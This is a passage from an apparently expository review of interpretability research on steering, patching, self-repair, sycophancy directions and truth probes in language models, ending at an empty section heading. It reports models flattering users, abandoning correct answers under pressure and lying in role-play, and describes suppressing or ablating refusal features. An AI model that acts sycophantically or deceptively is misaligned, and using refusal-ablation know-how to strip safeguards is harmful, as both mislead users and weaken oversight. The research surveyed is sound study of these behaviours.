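The researchers located the problem in attention. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and takes information mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, a query feature for needing an answer matches a key feature for being correct, so the head attends to the correct option. When the user states a harmful purpose, a feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect" becomes active in the query. It interacts negatively with key features for harmful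 content, which lowers attention to the correct option. The two options receive similar attention, and the model often chooses the wrong one.

The statements had lowered accuracy by 51.9 percentage points. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature recovered 44.9 of those points, or about 87% of the loss, and brought accuracy to 93%. Suppressing the feature only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads gave the same result, which supports the proposed mechanism. As with ablation results, the 87% is not strictly the share of the effect that passes through the feature.

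The features that detect harm were harder to control. Suppressing the identified feature on the correct option did not reliably restore accuracy, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggests that detection may be spread over more layers and features than "refuse and redirect" is. That would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that judging harm and deciding to refuse are separate in open-weight models.

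The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, answered every question correctly despite the harmful statements. The researchers don't know whether later training created the mechanism or brought an existing one into use. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

### Steering with an unnaturally large push

Successfully suppressing or steering a behavior does not show that the edited model works as it would on a natural input. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this with two simple tasks. A Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model translated English words into Spanish. Each prompt gave examples of the task followed by a new word. In some prompts, the researchers shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "dog" might go with the Spanish word for "cat".

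Steering made the models perform the task despite the shuffled examples, but it does not appear to have recreated the state the models have when the examples are correct. If it had, copying that state from a run with correct examples should also have worked. Copying the last token's activation at one layer produced less than 2% of the improvement that came from copying it at that layer and all later ones. The steering vectors were also much longer than the typical difference between runs with correct and shuffled examples, 77 times as long in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. When Shih and colleagues reduced the vectors to the length of that difference, they had little effect.

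These vectors must have worked without recreating the natural state at that layer. The researchers chose tasks and layers where steering was especially strong, so other cases may differ. This problem is less likely in Arditi and colleagues' refusal experiments, because they used pushes of a natural size.

The same paper includes an edit that the model did use in the normal way. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model's next step followed from the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. Changing the next move also changed the result as the rules required, which would not have happened if the edit merely favored one answer.

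A comparable test for refusal would check whether the model acts consistently on the edited coordinate across situations. Zhao and colleagues ran a simple version of this test by asking a follow-up question about whether a request could cause harm.

### Patching that opens a dormant path

Even patching a coordinate to a natural value can succeed by an unnatural route. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a tiny network. It takes a number x, computes three internal values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

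y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so the output equals x. The value h₁ varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The value h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. Only h₃ actually carries the signal.

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines h₁ and h₂ and leaves out h₃. With x = 1, the internal values are (1, 0, 1), and with x = 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Patching the coordinate along v from the second run into the first adds (2, 2, 0), giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. The patch uses the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, although the signal normally goes through neither.

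Makelov and colleagues found something similar in the small version of GPT-2. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John giving something away, the model names Mary as the recipient. They found a direction inside one MLP that seemed to carry the order of the two names. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output lowered that reduction to 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, so the MLP did not normally carry this signal.

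This MLP's internal activations have 3,072 numbers, but its output has only 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activations therefore have no effect on the output, which leaves plenty of room for misleading directions. The residual stream is safer because every later update to a token builds on it. A direction found there reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after the researchers removed the part of the direction that does not affect the main later heads.

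*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" and treats such directions as discoveries about how networks represent information. It also shows that the test can reject a good direction. In the tiny network, h₃ is the direction (0, 0, 1), which carries the signal. But part of this direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Without that part, patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would count h₃ as illusory even though it carries the signal.

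Wu and colleagues also point out that the 46.7% reduction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues still consider the reduction significant, because several components often contribute to one signal, and three components of this strength would change the answer. Another criticism concerns an experiment on changing the facts a model states, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts, so it would probably not work for others.

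The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Wu and colleagues take the 4.2% as a failure to find relevant structure in the MLP, and their experiments also found the name-order signal mainly in the residual stream. Atticus Geiger, who worked on the reply, also co-authored Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), the conference version of the original paper. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether a path that the model could use, but normally doesn't, is part of its mechanism. Such a path shouldn't count toward the share mediated, because the input's ordinary effect doesn't pass through it.

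Refusal directions in the residual stream are less exposed to this problem. Difference-in-means directions have some extra protection because activations along a dormant direction have the same average on both sets of inputs, so subtracting the averages leaves nothing along it. Optimization doesn't rule out dormant directions, which is one reason to check that real inputs can change a model's activations along an optimized refusal direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues tried to do.

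### Compensation by later layers

A dormant path can make a direction look more important than it is. Ablation can instead understate a direction's importance, because later parts of the model may make up for what the experimenter removes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much later components compensate when an individual attention head is ablated on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3. The researchers found this self-repair in models of various families and sizes. It was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, though sometimes the model did better without the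 head.

Self-repair happens partly because models rescale the residual stream before they use it. Ablation often reduces the stream's norm, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this, and they doubt that it has a single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one. They argue that some later components oppose the signal all the time, and that ablation merely makes the opposition disappear. They test this by varying the strength of the signal, λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for two opposite inputs, and −1 is the value for the opposite input. A later component's contribution to the answer should then follow a straight line:

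E(λ) = own + γλ

If "own" is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 normally and +1 when λ is 0. It follows the same rule in both cases, though an experimenter who saw only these two values might think it had switched on to repair the damage.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on judgments of true and false statements in four models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the strength of the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. Lines fitted to the responses at three strengths predicted the responses at two others fairly well. The researchers had selected components linked to words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not apply elsewhere. They did not study refusal.

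If refusal has similar counterweights, ablating its direction would also remove the opposition to it, and the drop in refusal would understate how much the coordinate normally adds. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured refusal at the end of the computation, so the 94.2% recovery is a net effect that includes whatever later layers do in response. It does not show how large the support and opposition were separately.

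### One vector with four effects

The idea of a share also assumes that the coordinate means roughly the same thing at every value. Hewitt shows that this can fail badly. He used optimization to find a single steering vector that produced four different behaviors at four different strengths, and only the intended one at each. One of the behaviors was writing in a negative tone.

Here a larger coordinate meant a different concept, rather than more of the same one, as is usually assumed. In a second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that steered toward different tasks, but whose sum steered toward an unrelated third task. This contradicts the assumption that adding two directions combines their concepts.

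Hewitt considers the objection that these vectors are unnatural, since he built them to behave strangely and a difference-in-means direction might not. He sees no clear reason to call a difference in means more natural, because an average of many activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is itself an odd object, and optimized vectors often steer better while doing less damage to the text. He accepts that a precise definition of naturalness may exist that excludes his examples, and he invites anyone who relies on the distinction to provide one and show that it does.

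This reply is partly persuasive, since the optimized refusal directions of Wollschläger and colleagues had smaller side effects on TruthfulQA than the difference-in-means ones. But the objection can also be made about the coordinate's values, whichever method found the direction, because a mediated share depends on what happens when the coordinate moves between values that real inputs produce. Hewitt's examples show that a network can respond very differently at different strengths, though they don't show that this happens within that range for refusal. They are a good reason to measure the response at several strengths, as Ahmad and colleagues did for judgments of truth, before inferring the effect of a small natural change from that of a large push.

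## Directions for sycophancy

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu could steer sycophancy through a coordinate that carried only about 30% of the natural effect they tested. This may be because sycophancy is several behaviors, or because the same words can be flattery in one conversation and an honest answer in another. A direction that makes a model agree more often may therefore not be a direction for sycophancy.

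### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates three behaviors. In sycophantic agreement, the model agrees with a user's wrong answer, such as that 18 − 12 is 5. In genuine agreement, the user's answer is correct and the model gives the same one. Sycophantic praise is flattery such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the user's answer is right.

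To rule out ignorance as an explanation, the researchers kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user gave no opinion. They also introduced the user as a professor, so that praise for doing a subtraction would be clearly excessive. They then computed a difference-in-means direction for each behavior from the activations at the end of the model's reply.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both at every depth. Four other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

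Steering was also selective. In the table, the number before the slash is how much steering changed the intended behavior, in percentage points, and the number after it is the larger of the changes in the other two behaviors. The figures are averages over all layers, including many where steering did little.

| Direction | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
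| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Praise and agreement clearly come apart. The split between the two kinds of agreement is harder to interpret, because it doesn't require a special signal for sycophancy. Suppose the activation contains a component a when the model has agreed with the user, and a perpendicular component f when its answer is false. If the examples include equal numbers of true and false agreements and disagreements, the direction for sycophantic agreement is proportional to a + f, and the one for genuine agreement to a − f. Their cosine similarity is

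(‖a‖² − ‖f‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖f‖²)

This is close to 1 while f is small and falls to 0 when the two components are equally long. The observed pattern would follow if the truth of the answer became prominent only in the middle layers. The selective steering would also follow, because adding a + f pushes the model both to agree and to answer falsely, and these pushes reinforce each other when the user's claim is false and cancel when it is true. Sycophantic agreement would then be a combination of two more basic signals. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

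The effects were much smaller on harder questions, where the user suggests a popular misconception. Qwen3-30B agreed with the misconception 49.8% of the time. Strong steering lowered this to 45.3% or raised it to 52.7%, and barely changed agreement with true claims. The researchers had no realistic benchmark for praise, so the evidence that praise can be steered comes from examples they constructed.

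Earlier researchers steered "sycophancy" with one vector, without making any of these distinctions. This can work even if sycophancy has several separate directions, because a vector computed from mixed examples partly overlaps with each direction and so shifts the model's activations along all of them at once.

### Testing both sides of a topic

A vector that reduces sycophancy might do so by making the model disagree with everything. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested for this by having the user take opposite sides of each topic in separate conversations. The 25 topics ranged from whether cats make better pets than dogs to whether the Earth is flat. The prompt told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer as a friend in a casual conversation, stated the user's view and asked for a yes or no.

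On seven topics, the unsteered model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. It agreed in every trial that cats are better and in 95% of trials that dogs are better. Testing only one side would have made the model look sycophantic on other topics where it wasn't. For example, it agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but only 16% of the time with the reverse, so it had a fairly stable preference for books.

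Buchan computed the steering direction at layer 8 by subtracting the average activation before an agreement from the average before a disagreement. Adding this direction cut agreement on the seven sycophantic topics by 89%, from a baseline of 93%. It also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. Agreement fell by 14% for true statements with a similar baseline, about 96%, and by 20% across all six clearly factual topics.

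This damage appears only when the user is right, so a test that used only false claims would miss it. For example, an experimenter might check that steering leaves factual answers alone by having the user claim that the Earth is flat. The unsteered model never agreed with that claim, so steering could not lower its agreement any further, and both models would get a perfect score. Even a direction that made the model answer "no" to everything would pass.

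The direction therefore affects more than sycophancy, but the two drops differ too much for it to be a uniform push toward disagreement. The lower of a topic's two agreement rates predicted how strongly steering would affect that topic, with a correlation of 0.88. On 12 new topics, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.84.

Buchan next asked whether the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently. For each kind, he found the ten directions along which the activations varied most. The two sets of directions overlapped by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 when he divided the same activations at random. But the steering direction lay about equally in both sets, with 31% of its squared length in the sycophantic set and 33% in the factual one. He concludes that the distinction can be read from the residual stream, but that steering along this direction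 cannot make use of it.

The low overlap may partly reflect the topics, since the sycophantic agreements were about pets and drinks and the factual ones about vaccines and moon landings. The equal projection is unsurprising, because Buchan built the direction from agreement and disagreement in general, a contrast that would not favor either kind of agreement.

Buchan suggests two possible reasons why sycophantic agreement fell so much further. The distinction may lie in a few attention heads whose signals become diluted in the residual stream, or the push may have different consequences as the model generates its reply. A simpler possibility is that the baselines only look alike. Twenty trials can't distinguish a 97% chance of agreeing from a 99.99% chance, but in log-odds these are about 3.5 and 9.2. A push of −5 would lower the first to 18% and the second only to 98.5%. The same push could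 therefore suppress weaker agreement while leaving near-certain answers almost unchanged.

The prompt also made a large difference. Without the instruction to answer as a friend, the model agreed on three of the sycophantic topics only 5% of the time. Under this neutral prompt, the same vector at half strength lowered agreement with three true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of only 3 points under the friendly prompt. The side effect was larger where there was hardly any sycophancy to remove. These results come from small samples on one model. Buchan also tried Mistral-7B, but steering lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of specificity.

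### Facts, opinions and borrowed roles

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divided sycophantic agreement into factual and opinion sycophancy. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a false claim and then gives in when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, it starts out neutral and then endorses the user's view. The researchers computed a steering vector and trained a probe for each type, then tested both on the other type. Each probe score below is the probability that the probe ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

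| Measurement | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual probe on facts / on opinions | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| Opinion probe on opinions / on facts | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |

In Gemma, the vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy each steered both types about equally well. In Llama, the matching vector moved factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points and opinion sycophancy by 59, while the other type's vector moved them by only 11 and 19. Sycophancy thus seems to be a single behavior in Gemma but two in Llama, so no definition of it could predict how many directions a model will have.

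Applying the two vectors separately in Llama reduced factual sycophancy to 9% and opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 11% and 14% for one combined vector. Some improvement was likely anyway, because two adjustable strengths allow more settings than one.

A direction also depends on the examples used to compute it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from two datasets that share no items. The directions had cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.96, but both datasets use the same format, in which a user describes himself, gives an opinion and offers two answers. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examines models that abandon a correct answer under pressure. It reports that a direction steered best when the example replies included an explicit phrase of agreement or disagreement, such as an apology for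 the supposed mistake.

A vector can reduce sycophancy without being derived from examples of it. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used existing vectors for playing a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate. These were nearly perpendicular to a purpose-built sycophancy vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. On average, they still reduced the preference for the user's answer 68% as much as the purpose-built vector in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B.

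The Gemma figure is more convincing than the Qwen figure, because in Qwen random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy on average, and the role vectors did better by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations. The researchers also gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones, and it answered all 16 correctly when steered toward the skeptic or the judge. The test is small, but a vector that merely caused disagreement would probably have failed it, since half the claims were true.

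### Steering attention heads

If the residual stream mixes sycophantic agreement with other kinds of agreement, intervening earlier, on the components that write to it, might help. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compares three places to steer in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B: the residual stream, the MLPs and individual attention heads. It studies one narrow behavior, in which the model answers a TruthfulQA question correctly, the user replies that the answer doesn't seem right, and the model switches to a wrong one.

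Probes could detect the behavior almost everywhere. In Gemma, probe accuracy reached 99.6% in the residual stream and 97.3% in the MLPs, but only a small group of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, gave high accuracy. Steering gave a different ranking of these components. The table shows how often an initially correct answer became wrong after the challenge.

| Steering | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
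|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

The Llama result is strong. The Gemma result is weaker than it looks. The reported percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, in which case reversals would have fallen only from 35 in 86 to 31 in 90. Gemma's accuracy after the challenge improved more clearly, from 43% to 54%.

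Genadi and colleagues found that the selected heads attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's apology, while the other heads they examined spread their attention over the whole conversation. This is a plausible reason why heads would matter, since steering the selected heads may weaken the objection's influence on the second answer.

However, the comparison doesn't show that the residual stream lacks a good steering direction. The researchers steered with the probes' directions, but Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe for a concept can be much worse for steering than a difference in means. A fairer comparison would use difference-in-means directions at all three places.

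### A negative result and how to check for one

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied similar behavior in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The models answered trivia questions and then faced one of four scripted challenges. Qwen replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8% of cases, and Llama did so in 43.1%. The researchers recorded the residual stream just before the second answer began and looked for a direction that separated the cases where the model gave in from those where it did not.

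A first attempt with Qwen used 52 cases from 13 questions. On the scale described above, a difference-in-means direction scored 0.53, close to guessing, on questions left out of the calculation. Testing on the same cases used to compute the direction gave 0.81, but that score was inflated by the overlap. Each group had 26 cases, so each case, with its peculiarities, contributed 1/26 of its group's average. In a space of 1,536 dimensions these small contributions add up, and each case lies closer to its own group's average even if the grouping is meaningless.

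The researchers then collected more data and applied four safeguards:

- They held out whole questions instead of single cases, because cases that share a question are nearly identical.
- They shuffled the labels within each question and repeated the analysis 20 times, to see what scores meaningless labels would give.
- They ran the same analysis on a signal that had to be present, namely whether the user had objected at all.
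- They fixed a minimum score of 0.70 in advance.

| Score | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| On the data used to compute the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| On held-out questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Known signal, on held-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Qwen's score barely passed the threshold from shuffled labels, and Llama's fell below it. Detecting the known signal, an objection, suggests that the code works. But the objection is plainly visible in the text, so detecting it is little evidence that the method can pick up faint signals.

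Aamir and Bin Adil didn't test whether steering would work. They treated a readable direction as a precondition and, as planned, didn't try steering when the probe scored below 0.70. But some of Sadeghi and Becker's directions steered well despite scoring below 0.70 as probes, so this cutoff could exclude useful directions. Pooling the four challenges may also have blurred the signal. Qwen gave in most often to a plain "Are you sure?" (49.7%) and less often to an emotional appeal (37.7%), while Llama gave in more often to the emotional appeal (52.4%) than to the plain question (37.8%). A direction may exist for one kind of pressure, or in larger models.

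The near-perfect probes of Genadi and colleagues may have partly detected an apology that the model had already written, because their example conversations include the second answer. Aamir and Bin Adil's probes had to predict the reversal before it happened, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

### Why sycophancy differs from refusal

Sufficiency is the best supported of the four claims about directions, although it doesn't hold in every model. On a 100-point scale, Yang and colleagues raised sycophancy by 26.5 points in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 in OLMo 3. Necessity is less certain, because most of these researchers subtracted a vector instead of ablating the direction, and subtraction can push the activation's coordinate along that direction well past its usual values. Specificity varies, with Buchan's general direction failing and the narrower directions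 of Vennemeyer and colleagues mostly passing. Uniqueness fails at least in Gemma 2 27B, where role vectors nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built vector had much of the same effect.

Refusal directions have a better record than sycophancy directions, possibly because sycophancy is poorly defined. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Almost all the experts (94%) considered sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviors count, especially subtle ones such as softening criticism to spare the user's feelings. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark that measures giving in to factual objections, but as the least sycophantic on one that measures validation and indirectness in personal advice. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people's ratings of chatbots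 separate into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, though the three share an overall factor.

These measures can move in opposite directions within one model. Yang and colleagues compared base models with the same models after instruction tuning, the stage that first trains a model on example answers. In all three model families, the tuned models abandoned correct answers less often but were more sycophantic when giving personal advice. In Tülu 3, the rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 59% to 51%, while the rate of sycophancy in personal advice rose from 48% to 75%. A vector computed from one type of example is therefore unlikely to control both behaviors.

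But a loose definition can't be the whole explanation. Refusal is a mixed category too, and all 11 category directions that the Qatar team studied in Gemma-2-9B could induce it. A precise definition doesn't guarantee a good direction either. Genadi and colleagues and Aamir and Bin Adil both studied one narrow behavior, and neither found a strong control for it in the residual stream.

The other explanation is that the mechanism is distributed. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu needed a far larger circuit to rebuild the sycophancy coordinate than the refusal one. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite answers to be progressively more or less sycophantic and kept the sparse-autoencoder features that rose steadily across the rewrites. Steering with these features reduced sycophancy more than steering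 with a single vector did. This is consistent with a distributed mechanism, although a method with more adjustable parts has an advantage anyway.

The second explanation seems to account for more of the contrast. Sycophantic replies, unlike refusals, share no standard opening that one direction could control. Yes-or-no questions do produce a standard opening, and Buchan's steering had a powerful effect on them, but honest agreement opens the same way. The poor definition mainly explains why directions from different studies disagree. It would help to separate the two explanations if researchers applied Aamir and Bin Adil's safeguards to one narrow behavior in a much larger model, testing individual attention heads as well as the residual stream. Finding a single strong direction would suggest that the definition is the main problem, while repeatedly failing to find one would suggest that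 the mechanism is distributed.

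## Directions for truth

A truth direction could track whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, or whether the model will output it. "Belief" here means an internal state that separates the statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. The three usually match. For example, a model that has learned that Paris is in France will give that answer when a user asks. But a model may believe a popular misconception it learned in training, and a sycophantic model may agree with a user's claim that it does not believe.

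Experimenters can label statements as true or false, but a model's activations can reflect only what the model has computed. Most studies therefore use facts so simple that the model's beliefs match the truth. This makes the experiments cleaner, but a direction that separates the true statements from the false ones could be tracking either truth or the model's beliefs.

### Early work, 2023 and 2024

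*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) starts from the finding that some attention heads in LLaMA models have clearly different activations for true and false answers. It reports that probes on these heads reached 83% accuracy on TruthfulQA, while the model's own answers were right only 30% of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a probe classifies an answer as true or false while the model has to write one, but they suggest that the model's activations contained information about the truth that its answers didn't reflect.

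The researchers then shifted a limited number of heads along the difference in means while the model wrote each token. In Alpaca, a chat model trained to follow instructions, truthfulness rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Some of this gain may come from the model saying less, since "I have no comment" can count as a truthful answer, and the method also made the model somewhat less helpful. Because the method uses a separate direction for each head, the result isn't evidence that a single direction controls truthfulness.

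Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether one direction could make a model treat false statements as true. They showed Llama-2 models two labeled examples, then a new statement such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", and measured the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" as the next word. Activation patching had shown that much of the relevant information is around the statement's final punctuation mark. They shifted the activations there along a difference-in-means direction, by the average gap between true and false statements in the data used to compute the direction.

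The table shows how much of the normal difference between true and false statements this shift reproduced. All the test statements were Spanish translations, which were not used to find any of the directions.

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations, with and without "not" | 85% | 97% | 81% | 95% |
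| Number comparisons, "larger" and "smaller" | 26% | 53% | 66% | 103% |
| Probable and improbable text | 70% | 54% | 68% | 27% |

These percentages are the closest this literature comes to measuring the share of an effect that a direction mediates. The percentage for moving false statements toward true approximates the natural indirect effect as a share of the total effect, and the percentage for moving true statements toward false approximates the total indirect effect as a share of the total effect. Both are approximations because the size of the shift comes from statements on other topics.

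The last row gives reason to doubt that the effect is specific to truth directions. Its direction comes from nonfactual text ending in either a likely or an unlikely word, yet it made the 13B model treat false statements as true almost as effectively as the city direction did. In the Spanish translations, truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so the model may partly be judging plausibility. Marks and Tegmark add that testing with simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish truth from common belief.

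### Negation and a second dimension

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had found that a probe trained on ordinary statements failed on the same statements with "not" in them. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why. They approximate the activation for a statement on a given topic as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the topic's average activation, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, which contain "not". The vector t_G points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The vector t_P does so only for affirmative statements, and its direction is reversed for negated ones.

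Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, with μ = (0, 0), t_G = (2, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). Four statements about Paris then have these activations:

| Statement | Truth | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (2, 2) |
| Paris is in Japan | False | (−2, −2) |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | (2, −2) |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−2, 2) |

If a researcher uses only the affirmative statements, the difference in means is (4, 4), which gives a direction of about (0.71, 0.71). This direction separates the two affirmative statements perfectly, but both negated statements have a coordinate of zero along it, so the probe can't distinguish them. With all four statements, the difference in means is (4, 0), and the first number alone classifies every statement correctly.

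The second number is positive whenever the sentence mentions the right country for Paris, even if the sentence contains "not". Marks and Tegmark had suggested that models might represent this sort of close association between two things separately from truth.

Bürger and colleagues found this structure at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B and in three other models. Statements with "and" or "or" did not seem to need a third dimension. On topics left out of training, their classifier was 94% accurate, about the same as logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe. On statements with "and" or "or", it was 75% accurate, compared with 70% for logistic regression.

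*Truth is Universal* also tested the classifier on lies that the model told in role-play, for example as a real-estate agent who needs to sell a house with termites. The classifier got 95% of the clear-cut replies right, compared with 79% for logistic regression. (The paper's conference slides give 93.8%.) This is good evidence that the classifier generalizes, though there were only 104 clear-cut replies, from 26 scenarios.

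The two dimensions turn out to depend on the layer. With the direction from affirmative statements, t_G + t_P, the gap between true and false negated statements is proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

The gap is zero when the vectors are equally long, as in the example. The probe gets negated statements backwards if t_P is longer and right if t_G is longer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports all three cases in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%, and a probe for affirmative city statements ranked nearly all negated ones backwards. At layer 12, each vector accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, and in the middle layers the same kind of probe began to work on negated statements too.

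The model seems to first compute whether the city and country match and only later apply the "not". Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in this computation that Bürger and colleagues happened to observe at layer 12. If so, a single direction describes truth poorly in the early layers but much better in later ones, at least for simple facts.

### A spectrum from general to specific

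Truth probes can fail on new topics as well as on negated statements. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to explain why some researchers found probes that worked on almost everything, while others found probes that worked only on the topic they were trained on. They propose that models contain truth directions of every degree of generality, and that a probe usually picks up a mixture of them.

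They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They also built two sets in which what is true, what is believed and what is said can differ.

In the sycophancy set, Llama-3.3-70B answered a science or math question, then answered it again after a user with impressive credentials endorsed one of the options. The researchers counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's option. In the matching honest cases, the user endorsed the model's original answer. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish the lies from the honest answers by detecting agreement.

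In the other set, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then went against what the user expected, and they counted it as the lie.

Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data, using the same scale as for the sycophancy probes, where guessing scores 0.5. A probe for any of the five kinds of truth also worked on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two sets of lies. The probe from the dishonest role-play scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, as one would expect if it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed. Yet a single probe that the researchers fitted to all the data did about as well on each kind as the separate probes.

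Other researchers had cited low cosine similarities between truth probes as evidence that the probes detect unrelated things. Ying and colleagues show that this is weak evidence, because activations hardly vary along most of the thousands of dimensions, and differences between probes in those dimensions don't matter. They weight the similarity of two probes, w_A and w_B, by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

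(w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

This formula predicts almost perfectly how well a probe transfers (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity). Its success is not very surprising, because it is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. But it means two probes can look nearly perpendicular and still agree about most statements.

The researchers isolated general directions by fitting a probe to all the data, removing its direction from the activations, and repeating the process on what was left. This gave five mutually perpendicular directions that worked across all the domains. The first was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain.

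They then removed the general directions and others that several domains shared, and fitted probes to one domain at a time. These probes were accurate in their own domain but close to chance in most others. In a separate experiment, they erased one kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds remained accurate on their own data, but some no longer transferred to each other. This suggests there are also directions that only some domains share.

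### A general direction that made answers worse

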